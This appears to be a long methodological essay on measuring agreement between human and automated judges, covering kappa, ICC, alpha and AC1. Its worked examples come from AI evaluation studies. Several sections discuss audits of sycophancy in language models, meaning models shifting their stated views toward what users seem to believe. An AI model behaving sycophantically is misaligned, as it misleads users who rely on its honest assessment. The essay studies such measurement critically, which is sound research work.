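The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.84 between Claude's accuracy and human accuracy on Paulo and Belrose's intruder task. The correlation could have been just as high even if Claude had been far less accurate than people on every feature.

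#### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is a measure for numerical scores. It has several forms. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten and ask researchers to say which one they used. When the same judges rate every item, the main choice is between consistency and absolute agreement:

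ICC for consistency = (I − R) / [I + (m − 1)R]

ICC for absolute agreement = (I − R) / [I + (m − 1)R + (m/N)(J − R)]

N is the number of items and m is the number of judges. The other three symbols are mean squares, which measure how much the scores vary:

- I is the variation between items. In the example, the items' average scores are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and the overall average is 3. The squared distances from 3 add up to 5. Multiplying by the number of judges and dividing by N − 1 gives I = 2 × 5/3 = 3.33.
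- J is the variation between judges. Their averages are 3.5 and 2.5, and the squared distances from 3 add up to 0.5. Multiplying by the number of items and dividing by m − 1 gives J = 4 × 0.5/1 = 2.
- R is the variation left over. It is 0 here, because the item and the judge together account for every score.

The ICC for consistency is therefore 3.33/3.33 = 1. For absolute agreement, the denominator also includes (2/4) × 2 = 1 for the difference in strictness, so the ICC is 3.33/4.33, or about 0.77.

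*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) suggests calculating both consistency and absolute agreement. If consistency is clearly higher, the judges differ systematically, as they do here. Researchers could then talk to the judges about where to draw the line, which is probably easier than dealing with disagreements that have no pattern.

These formulas measure the reliability of a single judge's score. Other forms of the ICC measure the reliability of the judges' average score, and that reliability is generally higher.

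Koo and Li note that an ICC can be low because the items are too similar, not only because judges disagree a lot. For example, the earlier pair of judges who marked five labels out of ten (from 2 to 10 and from 1 to 9) also differed by one point every time, but those labels varied more, so the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.95 instead of 0.77.

### Confidence intervals

Judges usually rate only a sample of explanations, and a different sample would give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how large this uncertainty is. For kappa, a simple approximation is:

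κ ± 1.96 × SE, where SE = √{O(1 − O) / [N(1 − E)²]}

SE is the standard error, N is the number of items, and O and E are the observed and expected agreement. In the first example, SE = √[0.80 × 0.20/(100 × 0.32²)] = 0.125, so the interval is wide even with 100 explanations, from 0.13 to 0.62.

With fewer items, the intervals are wider still. This table keeps raw agreement at 0.80 and changes only the number of items.

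| Items | Judges accept 80% (κ = 0.375) | Judges accept 50% (κ = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.07 to 0.82 | 0.31 to 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.03 to 0.72 | 0.38 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.13 to 0.62 | 0.44 to 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.52 to 0.68 |

To halve the width of an interval, researchers need four times as many items.

Published intervals are similar. In the study of the 27 reviews, the kappa of 0.46 had an interval from 0.03 to 0.89. *The reliability of a quality appraisal tool for studies of diagnostic reliability* had more than two raters rate 30 studies, and reported one kappa of 0.59 with an interval from 0.43 to 0.74. *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials* used the formula above on 232 recordings from infants' hearing tests and reported intervals from ±0.06 to ±0.12.

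Studies of AI explanations often have sample sizes near the low end of this range. For the 40 explanations in Liu and colleagues' study, the same approximation gives an interval of about 0.64 to 1 for the kappa on plausibility (0.826) and 0.38 to 0.78 for the kappa on the type of connection (0.576). The intervals overlap, so the judges may not really have agreed less about the type of connection. But overlap does not rule out a difference, particularly because the same people answered both questions about the same features. Calculating an interval for the difference itself would be a better check.

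The approximation is rough for small samples. For the kappa of 0.826, it gives an upper limit slightly above 1, the highest possible value. Bootstrapping is an alternative, and Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff recommends it for alpha. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the items, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

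Neither method accounts for the choice of judges. If researchers draw new samples of items but keep the same two judges, the interval does not show how much the figure would change with two other judges.

Some papers report only that agreement was significantly better than chance, which is a very low bar. Artstein and Poesio quote Cohen's own remark that such a result is "trivial", since researchers usually expect much more.

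For the ICC, Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied items and three raters. In their invented example of this size, the ICC is 0.932, with an interval from 0.879 to 0.965. This interval is much narrower than those for kappa in the table, but the raters in the example agree almost perfectly. Koo and Li advise judging reliability by the whole interval, not just the ICC.

### What counts as good agreement

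*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) gives the best-known labels for kappa values: below 0 is poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and 0.81 or more almost perfect.

Landis and Koch introduced these labels to discuss one example, in which two neurologists reviewed the records of patients who might have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists put each patient in one of four classes, from certain to doubtful or unlikely. They chose the same class for 43% of 149 patients in Winnipeg and 48% of 69 patients in New Orleans. Kappa is about 0.21 for Winnipeg and 0.30 for New Orleans, so both results are "fair". Landis and Koch gave no evidence for the boundaries between the labels and called those boundaries "clearly arbitrary".

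Other people have drawn the boundaries elsewhere. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of how clinicians classify blood flow patterns, uses both Landis and Koch's labels and a stricter set from McHugh. The same kappa can sound quite different:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 (first example) | Fair | Minimal |
| 0.576 (Liu and colleagues, type of connection) | Moderate | Weak |
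| 0.70 | Substantial | Moderate |
| 0.826 (Liu and colleagues, plausible connection) | Almost perfect | Strong |

Koo and Li label an ICC below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good, and above 0.9 as excellent.

Researchers who label text usually follow Krippendorff's cut-offs instead. They treat 0.80 or more as good reliability and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.80 to a comment in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Krippendorff had observed that correlations between coded variables tended not to be significant when reliability was below 0.80. In 1996, Carletta recommended the cut-offs to computational linguists, who applied them to kappa as well as alpha.

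Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff was very cautious about the lower cut-off and later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". They call deciding what level of agreement is adequate "little more than a black art".

The main objection to fixed cut-offs is that the level of agreement needed depends on the purpose, as *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* also notes. A kappa of 0.60 might be enough to compare the average quality of two sets of labels, but it would be less reassuring if one judge's verdict decided whether an overseer could rely on a "deception" feature.

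The kind of disagreement matters as well. Reidsma and Carletta trained a classifier on labels from simulated people. The classifier learned to ignore random mistakes, even if kappa was low, but when the people overused one label, it learned to do the same. Testing it against the same faulty labels then made it look better than it was, in some cases even when kappa was above 0.80.

This could affect studies such as the one by Kim and colleagues, in which a classifier extends experts' verdicts to features that no expert has checked. If the experts call too many features well explained, the classifier may do the same, and a high kappa would not rule this out.

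Cut-offs are still useful if researchers choose one in advance and explain why it suits their purpose. This at least prevents them from picking whichever set of labels makes their result sound best.

### Choosing a statistic

The choice of statistic depends mainly on the number of judges, the kind of answers and whether any ratings are missing. Whichever statistic researchers use, they should also report raw agreement, the number of items and a confidence interval. For two judges and a few categories, they can publish the full table of answers so that readers can calculate any of the other figures.

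| Judges and answers | Statistic | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, categories | Cohen's kappa | How often each judge used each category |
| Two judges, ordered scale | Weighted kappa | The weights |
| Three or more judges, categories, same number of ratings per item | Fleiss' kappa | Whether the same people rated every item |
| Any number of judges, missing ratings | Krippendorff's alpha | Whether the answers are categories, ranks or scores |
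| Numerical scores, and the actual scores matter | ICC for absolute agreement | The form of ICC and each judge's average score |
| Numerical scores, and only the differences between items matter | ICC for consistency | The form of ICC and each judge's average score |

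## How an agreement figure can mislead

An agreement figure can mislead readers even when the statistic is suitable and correctly calculated. The figure may depend more on how rare one answer was, or how often a judge called a tie, than on whether the judges saw the same things in the same items. Researchers also make choices, such as which pairs of judges to average, that readers cannot assess unless the paper reports them.

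### Rare answers

In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured sycophancy in 18 language models, meaning how far a model's stated support for a claim moves towards what the user seems to believe. Changing an answer in response to new evidence is not sycophantic, so they wanted prompts that revealed the user's opinion without giving new evidence. They used automated judges to flag any prompt that gave new evidence. To check the flags, they asked people the same question and, for 77 prompts, compared the automated verdict with the median human rating.

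| | People: new evidence | People: no new evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated judge: new evidence | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Automated judge: no new evidence | 5 | 71 | 76 |
| Total | 5 | 72 | 77 |

The verdicts match on 71 of the 77 prompts, so raw agreement is 92%. Other statistics for the same table give very different impressions:

| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.02 |
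| Gwet's AC1 | 0.92 |
| Agreement on positives | 0% |
| Agreement on negatives | 96% |

Agreement on positives is the share of all flags, whether from the automated judge or the people, that the other side matched. Here it is 2 × 0/(1 + 5) = 0. Agreement on negatives is the same calculation for unflagged prompts, 2 × 71/(76 + 72) ≈ 0.96. Kappa is slightly negative because the automated judge and the people agreed on slightly less than the 92.4% of prompts expected if each had flagged at random at their own rates.

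An automated judge that never flagged anything would have scored higher on two of these measures, agreeing with people on 72 of the 77 prompts (94%) and reaching an AC1 of 0.93. The actual judge's scores on those two measures therefore can't support a claim that it recognises new evidence.

The table doesn't show that the judge is bad, either. A judge that flagged one prompt at random would, 94% of the time, miss all five that the people flagged. If the judge's single flag had fallen on one of those five, kappa would have been 0.32 instead of −0.02. Botas and colleagues call this check uninformative, noting that flags were rare by design and that raters said they found the question confusing.

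### The dispute over kappa

Writing about medical research, Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) pointed out in *High Agreement but Low Kappa* that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one category dominates. They also noticed that kappa can be higher when judges differ in leniency. Suppose two judges agree on 60 of 100 explanations. If each accepts 70, kappa is 0.05. If one accepts 70 and the other only 30, kappa is 0.31, although these two judges seem less alike. A companion paper recommended reporting agreement on positives and on negatives separately.

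The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, a single figure that corrects for chance differently from kappa. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa, (O − E)/(1 − E), but for two categories it sets E to 2r(1 − r), where r is the average share of positive verdicts. For the 77 prompts, r is 6/154, or 0.039, so E is only 0.075.

Gwet's AC1 assumes that judges agree by chance only on items that at least one of them answers at random. It estimates the share of such items as 4r(1 − r), where r is the share of answers in one of the two categories, and assumes that half of them end in agreement. When nearly all the answers fall in one category, the estimate is close to zero, as if nearly all the items had been easy. But answers can also be lopsided because a judge ticks "no new evidence" every time without reading.

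Krippendorff argued in *A Dissenting View on So-Called Paradoxes of Reliability Coefficients* (2013) that a low coefficient is the right result when almost every item belongs to one category, because the data then contain little evidence that judges can tell the categories apart. On this view, researchers should collect more items from the rare category instead of changing the statistic.

If two judges each reject 90% of wrong explanations and accept 90% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of explanations no matter how many are wrong.

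| Share of explanations that are wrong | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on rejections | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 82% | 90% |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 36% | 32% |
| 1% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.78 | 17% | 8% |

Feinstein and Cicchetti were right that kappa misleads anyone who reads it as a measure of skill, since the judges are equally skilled in every row. But the last column shows that rejections become less reliable as wrong explanations become rarer. When only 1% of explanations are wrong, judges reject far more good explanations than wrong ones, so a single rejection is very weak evidence that an explanation is wrong. Kappa also falls as wrong explanations become rarer, while AC1 rises.

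The statistics measure different things. Raw agreement is how often a second judge would give the same verdict, and AC1 stays close to it when one answer dominates. Kappa is how much more the judges agreed than their own acceptance rates would predict, for this particular mix of items. Agreement on positives is how often a second judge would confirm the first judge's flag. When the rare answer is the important one, as with a wrong label on a "deception" feature, agreement on positives is probably the most useful statistic, provided the researchers also report the number of positives.

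Kappa can be high even when one answer is rare. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, compared an automated judge with the consensus of human raters on 73 responses. The raters considered nine of the responses sycophantic. The judge flagged six of these and no others, so agreement on positives was 80% and kappa was 0.78. With so few positives, though, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 1.00. If the judge had missed one more, kappa would have dropped to 0.69.

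This matters for another result in *Pander Score*, where the two automated judges that screened for new evidence gave the same label to 98.4% of prompts, but kappa was 0.28. Botas and colleagues correctly explain that the judges flagged only 0.6% and 1.5% of prompts, which makes chance agreement high and kappa low. But kappa was also low because the judges mostly flagged different prompts. The published figures imply that both judges flagged only about one in six of the prompts that either of them flagged. Kappa would have been much higher if they had flagged the same ones.

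The disagreement did little harm to the study because the researchers dropped any prompt that either judge flagged. It would have mattered more if they had needed to know which prompts actually contained new evidence.

### Ties and shared preferences

Researchers often let judges call a tie when comparing two explanations. Some judges call ties more readily than others, which can lower agreement even if they would pick the same explanation when forced to choose.

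Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, studied models that make predictions from intensive-care records. A language model wrote two explanations of each prediction. One used labelled concepts from the researchers' new sparse autoencoder, such as "Progressive AKI" (acute kidney injury), and the other used a list of the most influential measurements. Four specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, compared the explanations for 50 patient records. They chose which one:

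- better identified clinical concepts instead of listing single abnormal values
- would be more useful for deciding what to do next
- more faithfully reported the analysis it was based on.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.04 for concepts, 0.18 for usefulness and −0.06 for faithfulness. Yeo and colleagues attribute these low figures partly to some clinicians calling ties more often than others, and partly to real disagreement about borderline cases. Their counts for two of the questions show how large the differences were. Each cell gives the number of records for which the clinician preferred the new method, preferred the older method, or called a tie.

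| Clinician | Concepts: new / older / tie | Faithfulness: new / older / tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 / 8 / 4 | 3 / 2 / 45 |
| 2 | 30 / 20 / 0 | 21 / 29 / 0 |
| 3 | 30 / 3 / 17 | 14 / 13 / 23 |
| 4 | 36 / 9 / 5 | 6 / 3 / 41 |

The clinicians' different use of ties convincingly explains their low agreement on faithfulness. Clinician 1 called 45 ties and Clinician 2 called none, so they could have agreed on at most five records, whatever they thought of the AI explanations.

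There were fewer ties for concepts. When both clinicians in a pair chose an explanation, they chose the same one in 153 of 226 comparisons, or 68%. This looks well above the 50% expected if both had chosen at random.

Chance agreement is higher than 50%, however, because all four clinicians leaned towards the new method. When they took a side, they chose it between 60% and 91% of the time. Clinician 1 chose it in 83% of cases and Clinician 4 in 80%, so they would have agreed about 70% of the time even if their choices were independent (0.83 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.20). Across all six pairs, the same calculation gives about 64%, or 145 of the 226 comparisons. The clinicians agreed on only eight more than that. This is a kappa of about 0.10, so ties explain little of the low agreement about concepts.

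A low kappa is compatible with the finding that clinicians preferred the new method. The majority chose it for 39 of the 50 records, and the clinicians did not know which method had produced which explanation. Kappa depends on whether they agreed about the exceptions. If one method is better for nearly every patient, there are few exceptions to agree about, and kappa may well be low. Yeo and colleagues therefore treat overall preferences as their main result. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but one clinician's choice would not be a reasonable basis for deciding which explanation is better for a particular patient.

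Judges can also share a preference for a reason other than the one researchers have in mind. When researchers removed the concept labels and repeated the comparison with an automated judge, the new method won 24 times and lost 23. Much of its earlier advantage seems to have come from the labels, which a language model had written.

Researchers who allow ties should define them for the judges, for example as "I would not mind which of these I received". They can also ask judges who call a tie which way they lean, so that readers can see agreement with and without ties.

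### Generous wording

Readers often remember the adjective used to describe agreement but not the figure itself. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026) tested explanations of an automatic control system's actions, such as turning on the heating in a greenhouse before a forecast cold spell. Four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists rated the explanations from 1 to 5. For greenhouse scenarios that the experts had in common, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy.

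The paper's appendix describes the agreement on clarity, 0.26, as "moderate", while the main text describes it as low. By Krippendorff's cut-offs, 0.26 is far too low for even tentative conclusions. Elsewhere, the main text refers to "strong consensus" on clarity and moderate agreement on accuracy and trust, but gives only the average ratings as evidence.

The average clarity rating was 3.43, which does not show whether the experts agreed. If they all chose 3 or 4, alpha might be low simply because the ratings hardly varied. The experts would then have agreed that the explanations were fairly clear, but their ratings would be little help in finding the clearest ones.

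Naagarajan and colleagues defend their low agreement partly by arguing that it is normal in this field, citing earlier work with alphas between −0.08 and 0.31. This may be a good reason not to single out their study, but it does not make their ratings more reliable.

Their other defence is that the experts agreed more about which method was better. In direct comparisons, experts preferred the new method to two widely used alternatives 62% to 71% of the time. As with the clinicians, this is evidence that they preferred a method, not that they agreed about particular explanations. If two experts each preferred the new method in 68% of scenarios, but chose independently of each other, they would agree in only 56% of them.

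A paper can leave little room for misunderstanding by giving the number first and naming the scale that any adjective comes from, as in "Alpha was 0.26, below Krippendorff's lower cut-off of 0.667." Researchers sometimes count ratings within one point of each other as agreement, which makes a low alpha look less worrying than it should.

### Choosing pairs and scales

The five raters in *The Granularity Gap* were Keough, three of Keough's relatives and one other person. Not all of them rated every response, so the responses that two raters had in common varied from pair to pair.

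The first version of the paper reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 for three "primary" annotators and concluded that people could recognise sycophancy consistently. A later version withdraws that figure because Keough could not reproduce it from the ratings with any grouping of raters. It seems to have come from an early draft in which three annotators rated 18 responses. Keough had chosen those three after excluding a fourth who did not agree with any of the others.

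Leaving out a judge who disagrees with the others will almost always raise agreement. Sometimes there is a good reason to do this, such as when the judge failed control items or misunderstood the scale. Disagreement alone is not a good reason, because the outlier may be the only one who noticed a problem. Excluding people for disagreeing also leaves a group selected for agreement, so the resulting figure cannot show how well other people would agree.

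The new version gives several figures for the same raters:

| What the figure covers | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict, average of nine pairs | 0.58 |
| Yes-or-no verdict, average of all ten pairs | 0.52 |
| Yes-or-no verdict, the two main annotators on 50 shared responses | 0.54 |
| All five raters, on the responses that all of them rated (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.31 |
| Sycophancy score from 1 to 5, average of all ten pairs | 0.21 |

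The tenth pair had 18 responses in common, and one of the two raters gave all 18 the same verdict. Keough says this makes kappa undefined and counts it as zero in the average of ten. Whether kappa is undefined depends on the other rater. If that person used both verdicts, observed agreement equals chance agreement and kappa is exactly zero, so the pair belongs in the average. If that person also gave that verdict all 18 times, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined. Counting it as zero would then be unfair to two raters who agreed on every response. Readers need to see the ratings to tell which case applies.

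A plain average of the pairwise kappas also gives a pair of judges with 18 shared responses as much weight as a pair with 50, although the first pair's kappa is much less certain. Krippendorff's alpha would avoid this because it uses all the ratings at once.

The choice of scale makes a larger difference. The audit is mainly about how sycophantic a response is, but the 0.58 measures agreement on whether it is sycophantic. On the severity scale, average kappa was 0.21. Part of this drop may come from the statistic, because a weighted kappa might be higher if this one is unweighted. Still, Keough found the same pattern when comparing the automated judge with people. Kappa was 0.78 for whether a response was sycophantic, but the rank correlation between their severity scores was 0.23. Keough warns readers not to treat the 0.78 as support for the severity scores.

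The same paper shows how comparing two agreement figures can mislead. Its first version reported that the automated judge's repeated votes agreed at a kappa of 0.88 for older Gemini models but only 0.49 for the newest ones, and suggested that sycophancy had become subtler and harder to judge. But the 0.49 came from a different automated judge, on a subset of 200 responses. When Keough used the same judge's votes for both groups, the figures were 0.81 and 0.84, so the newer models had not caused the drop.

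### Corrections after the fact

Judges sometimes record an answer they did not intend, or software shows them a garbled item. Researchers may reasonably correct such errors, but if they look for them only where judges disagree, the corrections can make the agreement figure too high.

Rechecking only the cases where judges disagree can raise agreement but never lower it. Suppose two judges each accept half of 100 explanations and disagree on 20, so raw agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.60. The researchers ask them to look at those 20 again, and eight of the disagreements turn out to be slips. Correcting them raises raw agreement to 88% and kappa to about 0.76. But nobody has rechecked the 80 agreements. If four of those were also due to slips, the correct figures would be 84% and about 0.68.

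Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) handled a similar problem well in *Human Interventions as Labels*, although they corrected a model's results, not an agreement figure. They edited language models to stop them asking needless questions. For one model, their software read past the end of the reply, so an answer such as "d1" became "d1user". This made the unedited model look worse than it was and exaggerated the benefit of every edit.

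The researchers found the fault by checking whether the unedited model behaved the same way in the evaluation as it had during data collection. They fixed the software, added a test for the fault and reported results from the fixed version. They also disclosed that they already knew, when they investigated, that the error had favoured their method.

In the same study, people who didn't know the study's own verdicts checked the rule for deciding when a question was needless. Kappa was between 0.90 and 0.97. If the replies they read had been garbled, kappa might have been lower even if their opinions didn't differ.

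A correction to an agreement figure is easier to defend if:

- the researchers can show the cause without referring to the other judge's answer, as with a software log
- they apply the same check to every item, including those on which the judges agreed
- the person who makes the correction does not know whether it will raise or lower agreement.

A change of mind is different because the first answer was a real judgment. The expert in Kim and colleagues' study may well have reached a better verdict by coming round to the description "missing", but another expert working alone might make the same first judgment. If judges change their answers after talking to each other, the new agreement figure measures how well they can reach a consensus, and researchers should not present it as agreement between independent judges.

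Researchers should report agreement both before and after correcting any slips the judges made. The uncorrected figure describes the procedure as people carried it out, so it is the better guide for someone who will rely on a single judge's unchecked verdict. The corrected figure is a better estimate of how far the judges' opinions matched.

Changes to the rules for including data should also be reported openly. In one part of their study, Botas and colleagues kept only items with at least four usable human ratings. In the part that covered new evidence, this rule would have left 43 items for their main comparison, so they lowered the minimum to three and kept 114. They report both numbers and the reason, so readers can see that some median ratings come from only three people.

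### Judges in a hurry

An agreement figure can also mislead if the judges don't read the items. In another part of the *Pander Score* study, 99 people read a prompt and a model's response and estimated how strongly the response supported a claim. A typical item had 340 words, which takes about 82 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, but the median time spent was 49 seconds. People gave 71% of the ratings in less than the estimated reading time, and they passed both attention checks for only 45% of all ratings.

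Botas and colleagues set a minimum time of about 20 seconds for a typical item, only a quarter of the estimated reading time. This stops people from clicking straight through, but not from skimming. For their main results, the researchers used only ratings from people who had passed both checks and said they understood the item.

Haste can lower or raise agreement. People who guess will lower it, but people who skim may raise it by relying on the same shortcut, such as judging a response by its opening sentence. If a response begins "You're right to be concerned" and later rejects the user's claim, hurried readers may all agree that it supports the claim, an error that a slower reader would avoid.

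Removing fast ratings could lower agreement while leaving a more accurate set of judgments. Researchers can test for this by calculating agreement separately for faster and slower ratings. They should choose the cutoff time in advance. Speed is only a rough guide to accuracy, because an expert may need less time than a newcomer.

### What readers need to recalculate the figure

These studies differ in how much readers can recalculate. Readers can work out every statistic for the 77 prompts because the paper gives the number of flags on each side and the overlap. The published counts for the clinicians allow readers to estimate chance agreement, but do not show which records each pair disagreed on. The averages and alphas in the control-system study do not show whether the experts disagreed or gave every explanation much the same rating.

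The most useful thing researchers can publish is a file with one row for each rating. Botas and colleagues released their human ratings in this way, with numbers in place of names. Each row should contain:

- a code for the item and a code for the judge
- the answer the judge first gave, including ties and "unsure"
- any corrected answer, with the reason for the change
- the time the judge took
- whether the researchers excluded the rating, and under which rule.

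The paper itself should give the exact question and answer options, explain how the researchers chose the items and judges, and say when they set the rules for excluding data. It should also name the statistic and any weights, and explain how the researchers handled pairs of judges for which the statistic was undefined. If they cannot share individual ratings, they can publish a table of answers for each pair of judges, like the one for the 77 prompts.

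## Choosing judges: what expertise changes

Before collecting any ratings, researchers have to decide who will give them. Experts may seem the obvious choice, but expertise could change three different things:

- Strictness is how low a judge's marks tend to be, or how often the judge rejects an explanation.
- Consistency is how steadily a judge applies a standard. A consistent judge would give the same explanation the same mark a month later. Researchers rarely collect repeat ratings, so they usually check whether different judges rank the explanations in the same way.
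- Accuracy is how often a judge is right.

Suppose 90 of 100 feature labels are right. An expert who rejects every label is perfectly consistent but right about only 10. A beginner who accepts every label is just as consistent and right about 90. Real judges are less extreme, but for the same reason we can't tell from a difference in average marks which group is more accurate.

### Beginners and experts rating the same system

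In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested software that answers questions about the parts of a neural network, such as "What does dimension 47 encode?" The software keeps statistics about each part in structured records called Manifestation Units, and a language model uses these records to write the answer. They applied it to a network that generates faces and one that sorts pictures into ten classes, such as dogs and ships.

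Beginners, intermediates and experts rated the answers from 1 to 5 on seven criteria: comprehensibility, faithfulness, correctness, usefulness, specificity, trustworthiness and coherence. The paper's reliability tables list nine judges, although its main text mentions 15. If nine judges each rated every answer, there were 35 answers about the face network and 33 about the picture classifier.

| | Face network | Picture classifier |
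|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 315 | 297 |
| Beginners' average mark | 4.17 | 4.40 |
| Intermediates' average mark | 4.11 | 4.00 |
| Experts' average mark | 3.76 | 3.75 |
| ICC for absolute agreement, one judge | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.021 | −0.009 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.022 | −0.009 |
| Exact agreement | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Agreement within one point | 78.4% | 75.9% |

The agreement figures are averages over the seven criteria. Experts gave lower average marks than beginners on every criterion for both networks, which is good evidence that these experts were stricter. The study also measured how much the judges agreed, but not whether they were right.

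For the face network, experts rated correctness 3.63 on average, while beginners rated it 4.29. Chouman and colleagues call the experts' scepticism appropriate, but in a separate automated check, more than 94% of answers quoted the stored statistics correctly. The experts may have noticed problems that this check does not cover, such as a poor interpretation of a correct number, or they may have been too harsh.

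Two automated judges gave higher marks than people overall. Claude Opus averaged 4.60 and 4.52 for the two networks, and GPT-5.1 averaged 4.25 and 4.27, compared with 4.01 and 4.05 from people. GPT-5.1's marks were higher mostly on comprehensibility and coherence, and slightly lower than people's on correctness. The comparison also depends on the expertise of the people. For the picture classifier, GPT-5.1's average was about half a point above the experts' but slightly below the beginners'.

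### Does strictness explain the low agreement?

The published figures give little support to two arguments that Chouman and colleagues make. The first is that the ICC and alpha are low because experts are systematically stricter, not because the judges disagree at random. The second is that agreement within one point shows strong practical agreement.

An alpha near zero means two ratings of the same answer differ about as much as two ratings picked at random from the whole set. Judges who ignored the answers and assigned the same mix of marks at random would therefore agree within one point about as often as these judges did.

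Suppose judges give 32% fives, 45% fours, 16% threes, 6% twos and 1% ones. These invented shares give an average of 4.01, the same as the real average for the face network. Two judges who picked marks at random in these proportions would be within one point of each other 79% of the time, close to the real figure of 78.4%.

The difference between expertise groups is also too small to explain the low ICC. For the face network, 46.3% of pairs of ratings differed by exactly one point and 21.6% by two or more, so the average squared difference was at least 0.463 × 1 + 0.216 × 4 = 1.33. The variance of the ratings is half the average squared difference, so it was at least 0.66. Assuming the three groups were equal in size, the variance between their averages is only 0.033, about 5% of that minimum. For the picture classifier, the same calculation gives about 10%. Removing the differences between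 groups would raise both ICCs to only about 0.07.

Individual judges may differ more than the groups do, because one very strict member and one very lenient one can cancel out in a group average. The gap between the ICC and alpha is a clue to such differences. Strong personal habits pull alpha below the ICC, because two ratings picked at random from the whole set sometimes come from the same judge, which makes them more alike, but two ratings of the same answer never do.

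If all nine judges rated every answer, the gap suggests that personal differences in strictness account for roughly 40% of the variance for the face network and 60% for the picture classifier. These estimates are rough, partly because alpha may have treated the marks as ranks instead of scores. Chouman and colleagues could be right that strictness matters a lot, but most of the differences in strictness seem to be personal and have little to do with expertise. Even without these differences, the ICC would be only about 0.11 for the face network and 0.16 for the classifier, so the judges would still have ranked the answers very differently.

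Chouman and colleagues also report Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges rank things in the same order. It was low for both the face network (0.260) and the classifier (0.083). These figures describe how judges ranked the seven criteria, not the answers, so two judges could agree that the answers were more coherent than useful but disagree about which answers were best.

Another possible cause is that the answers, all from the same software, hardly differed in quality. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) gives a similar lack of variation as one reason why two experts' ratings of overall quality had an ICC of −0.15. The experts differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of AI output in the study.

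Three kinds of data would help to decide between these explanations:

- Individual ratings would show how strict each judge was, and researchers could use them to compare the ICCs for consistency and absolute agreement.
- Repeat ratings would show how much each judge's marks vary by chance.
- Control items, such as a description of the wrong part of the network, would help too. If all the judges gave them low marks, the low ICC probably came from the similarity of the real answers.

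### Experts with different standards

Experts can disagree even after training together. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists each rate the same 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising with them, and they didn't know which model had written each response. The ICC for a single expert ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The study measured strictness and agreement, but it had no lay judges or correct answers, so it can't show whether expertise makes judges more accurate.

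When Experts A and C disagreed, Expert A usually gave the higher mark. Expert A's mark was higher in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. If they had differed only by chance, these shares would have been about equal.

The largest gap was on the boundaries scale, which covers how clearly a response explains the AI's limits and when to seek professional help. Expert A averaged 3.82 and Expert C averaged 2.13. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A rated 4.

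Interviews revealed why. Expert C gave a high mark only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Suppose a response says "Please talk to your doctor about this" but never mentions that it comes from an AI. Expert A would probably approve and Expert C would not, although both read it correctly.

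Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would help, because the experts disagree about what an AI should do. But the scale may be part of the problem. The response about the doctor doesn't fit the description of a 2 (has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment) or a 4 (states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed).

Researchers could instead ask separately whether the response says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. The experts would probably agree on both. They might still disagree about whether a disclaimer is necessary, but the researchers could then see that disagreement and decide which standard to use.

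Alpha for boundaries was −0.203. A large constant difference between judges is enough to make alpha negative, as described above, and Expert C's marks hardly varied. The negative value therefore does not mean that the experts ranked the responses in opposite orders.

Expert C gave the lowest average marks for boundaries and empathy, but the highest on the two scales for potential harm (4.73 and 4.78). Jafari and colleagues interpret these high marks as a sign that Expert C saw more harm, but in their rubric a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm". If Expert C followed the rubric, they were the strictest judge of boundaries and the most lenient judge of harm. Correcting for strictness by adding the same amount to all of Expert C's marks would move the harm ratings further from the other experts' ratings.

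### Telling stable differences from noise

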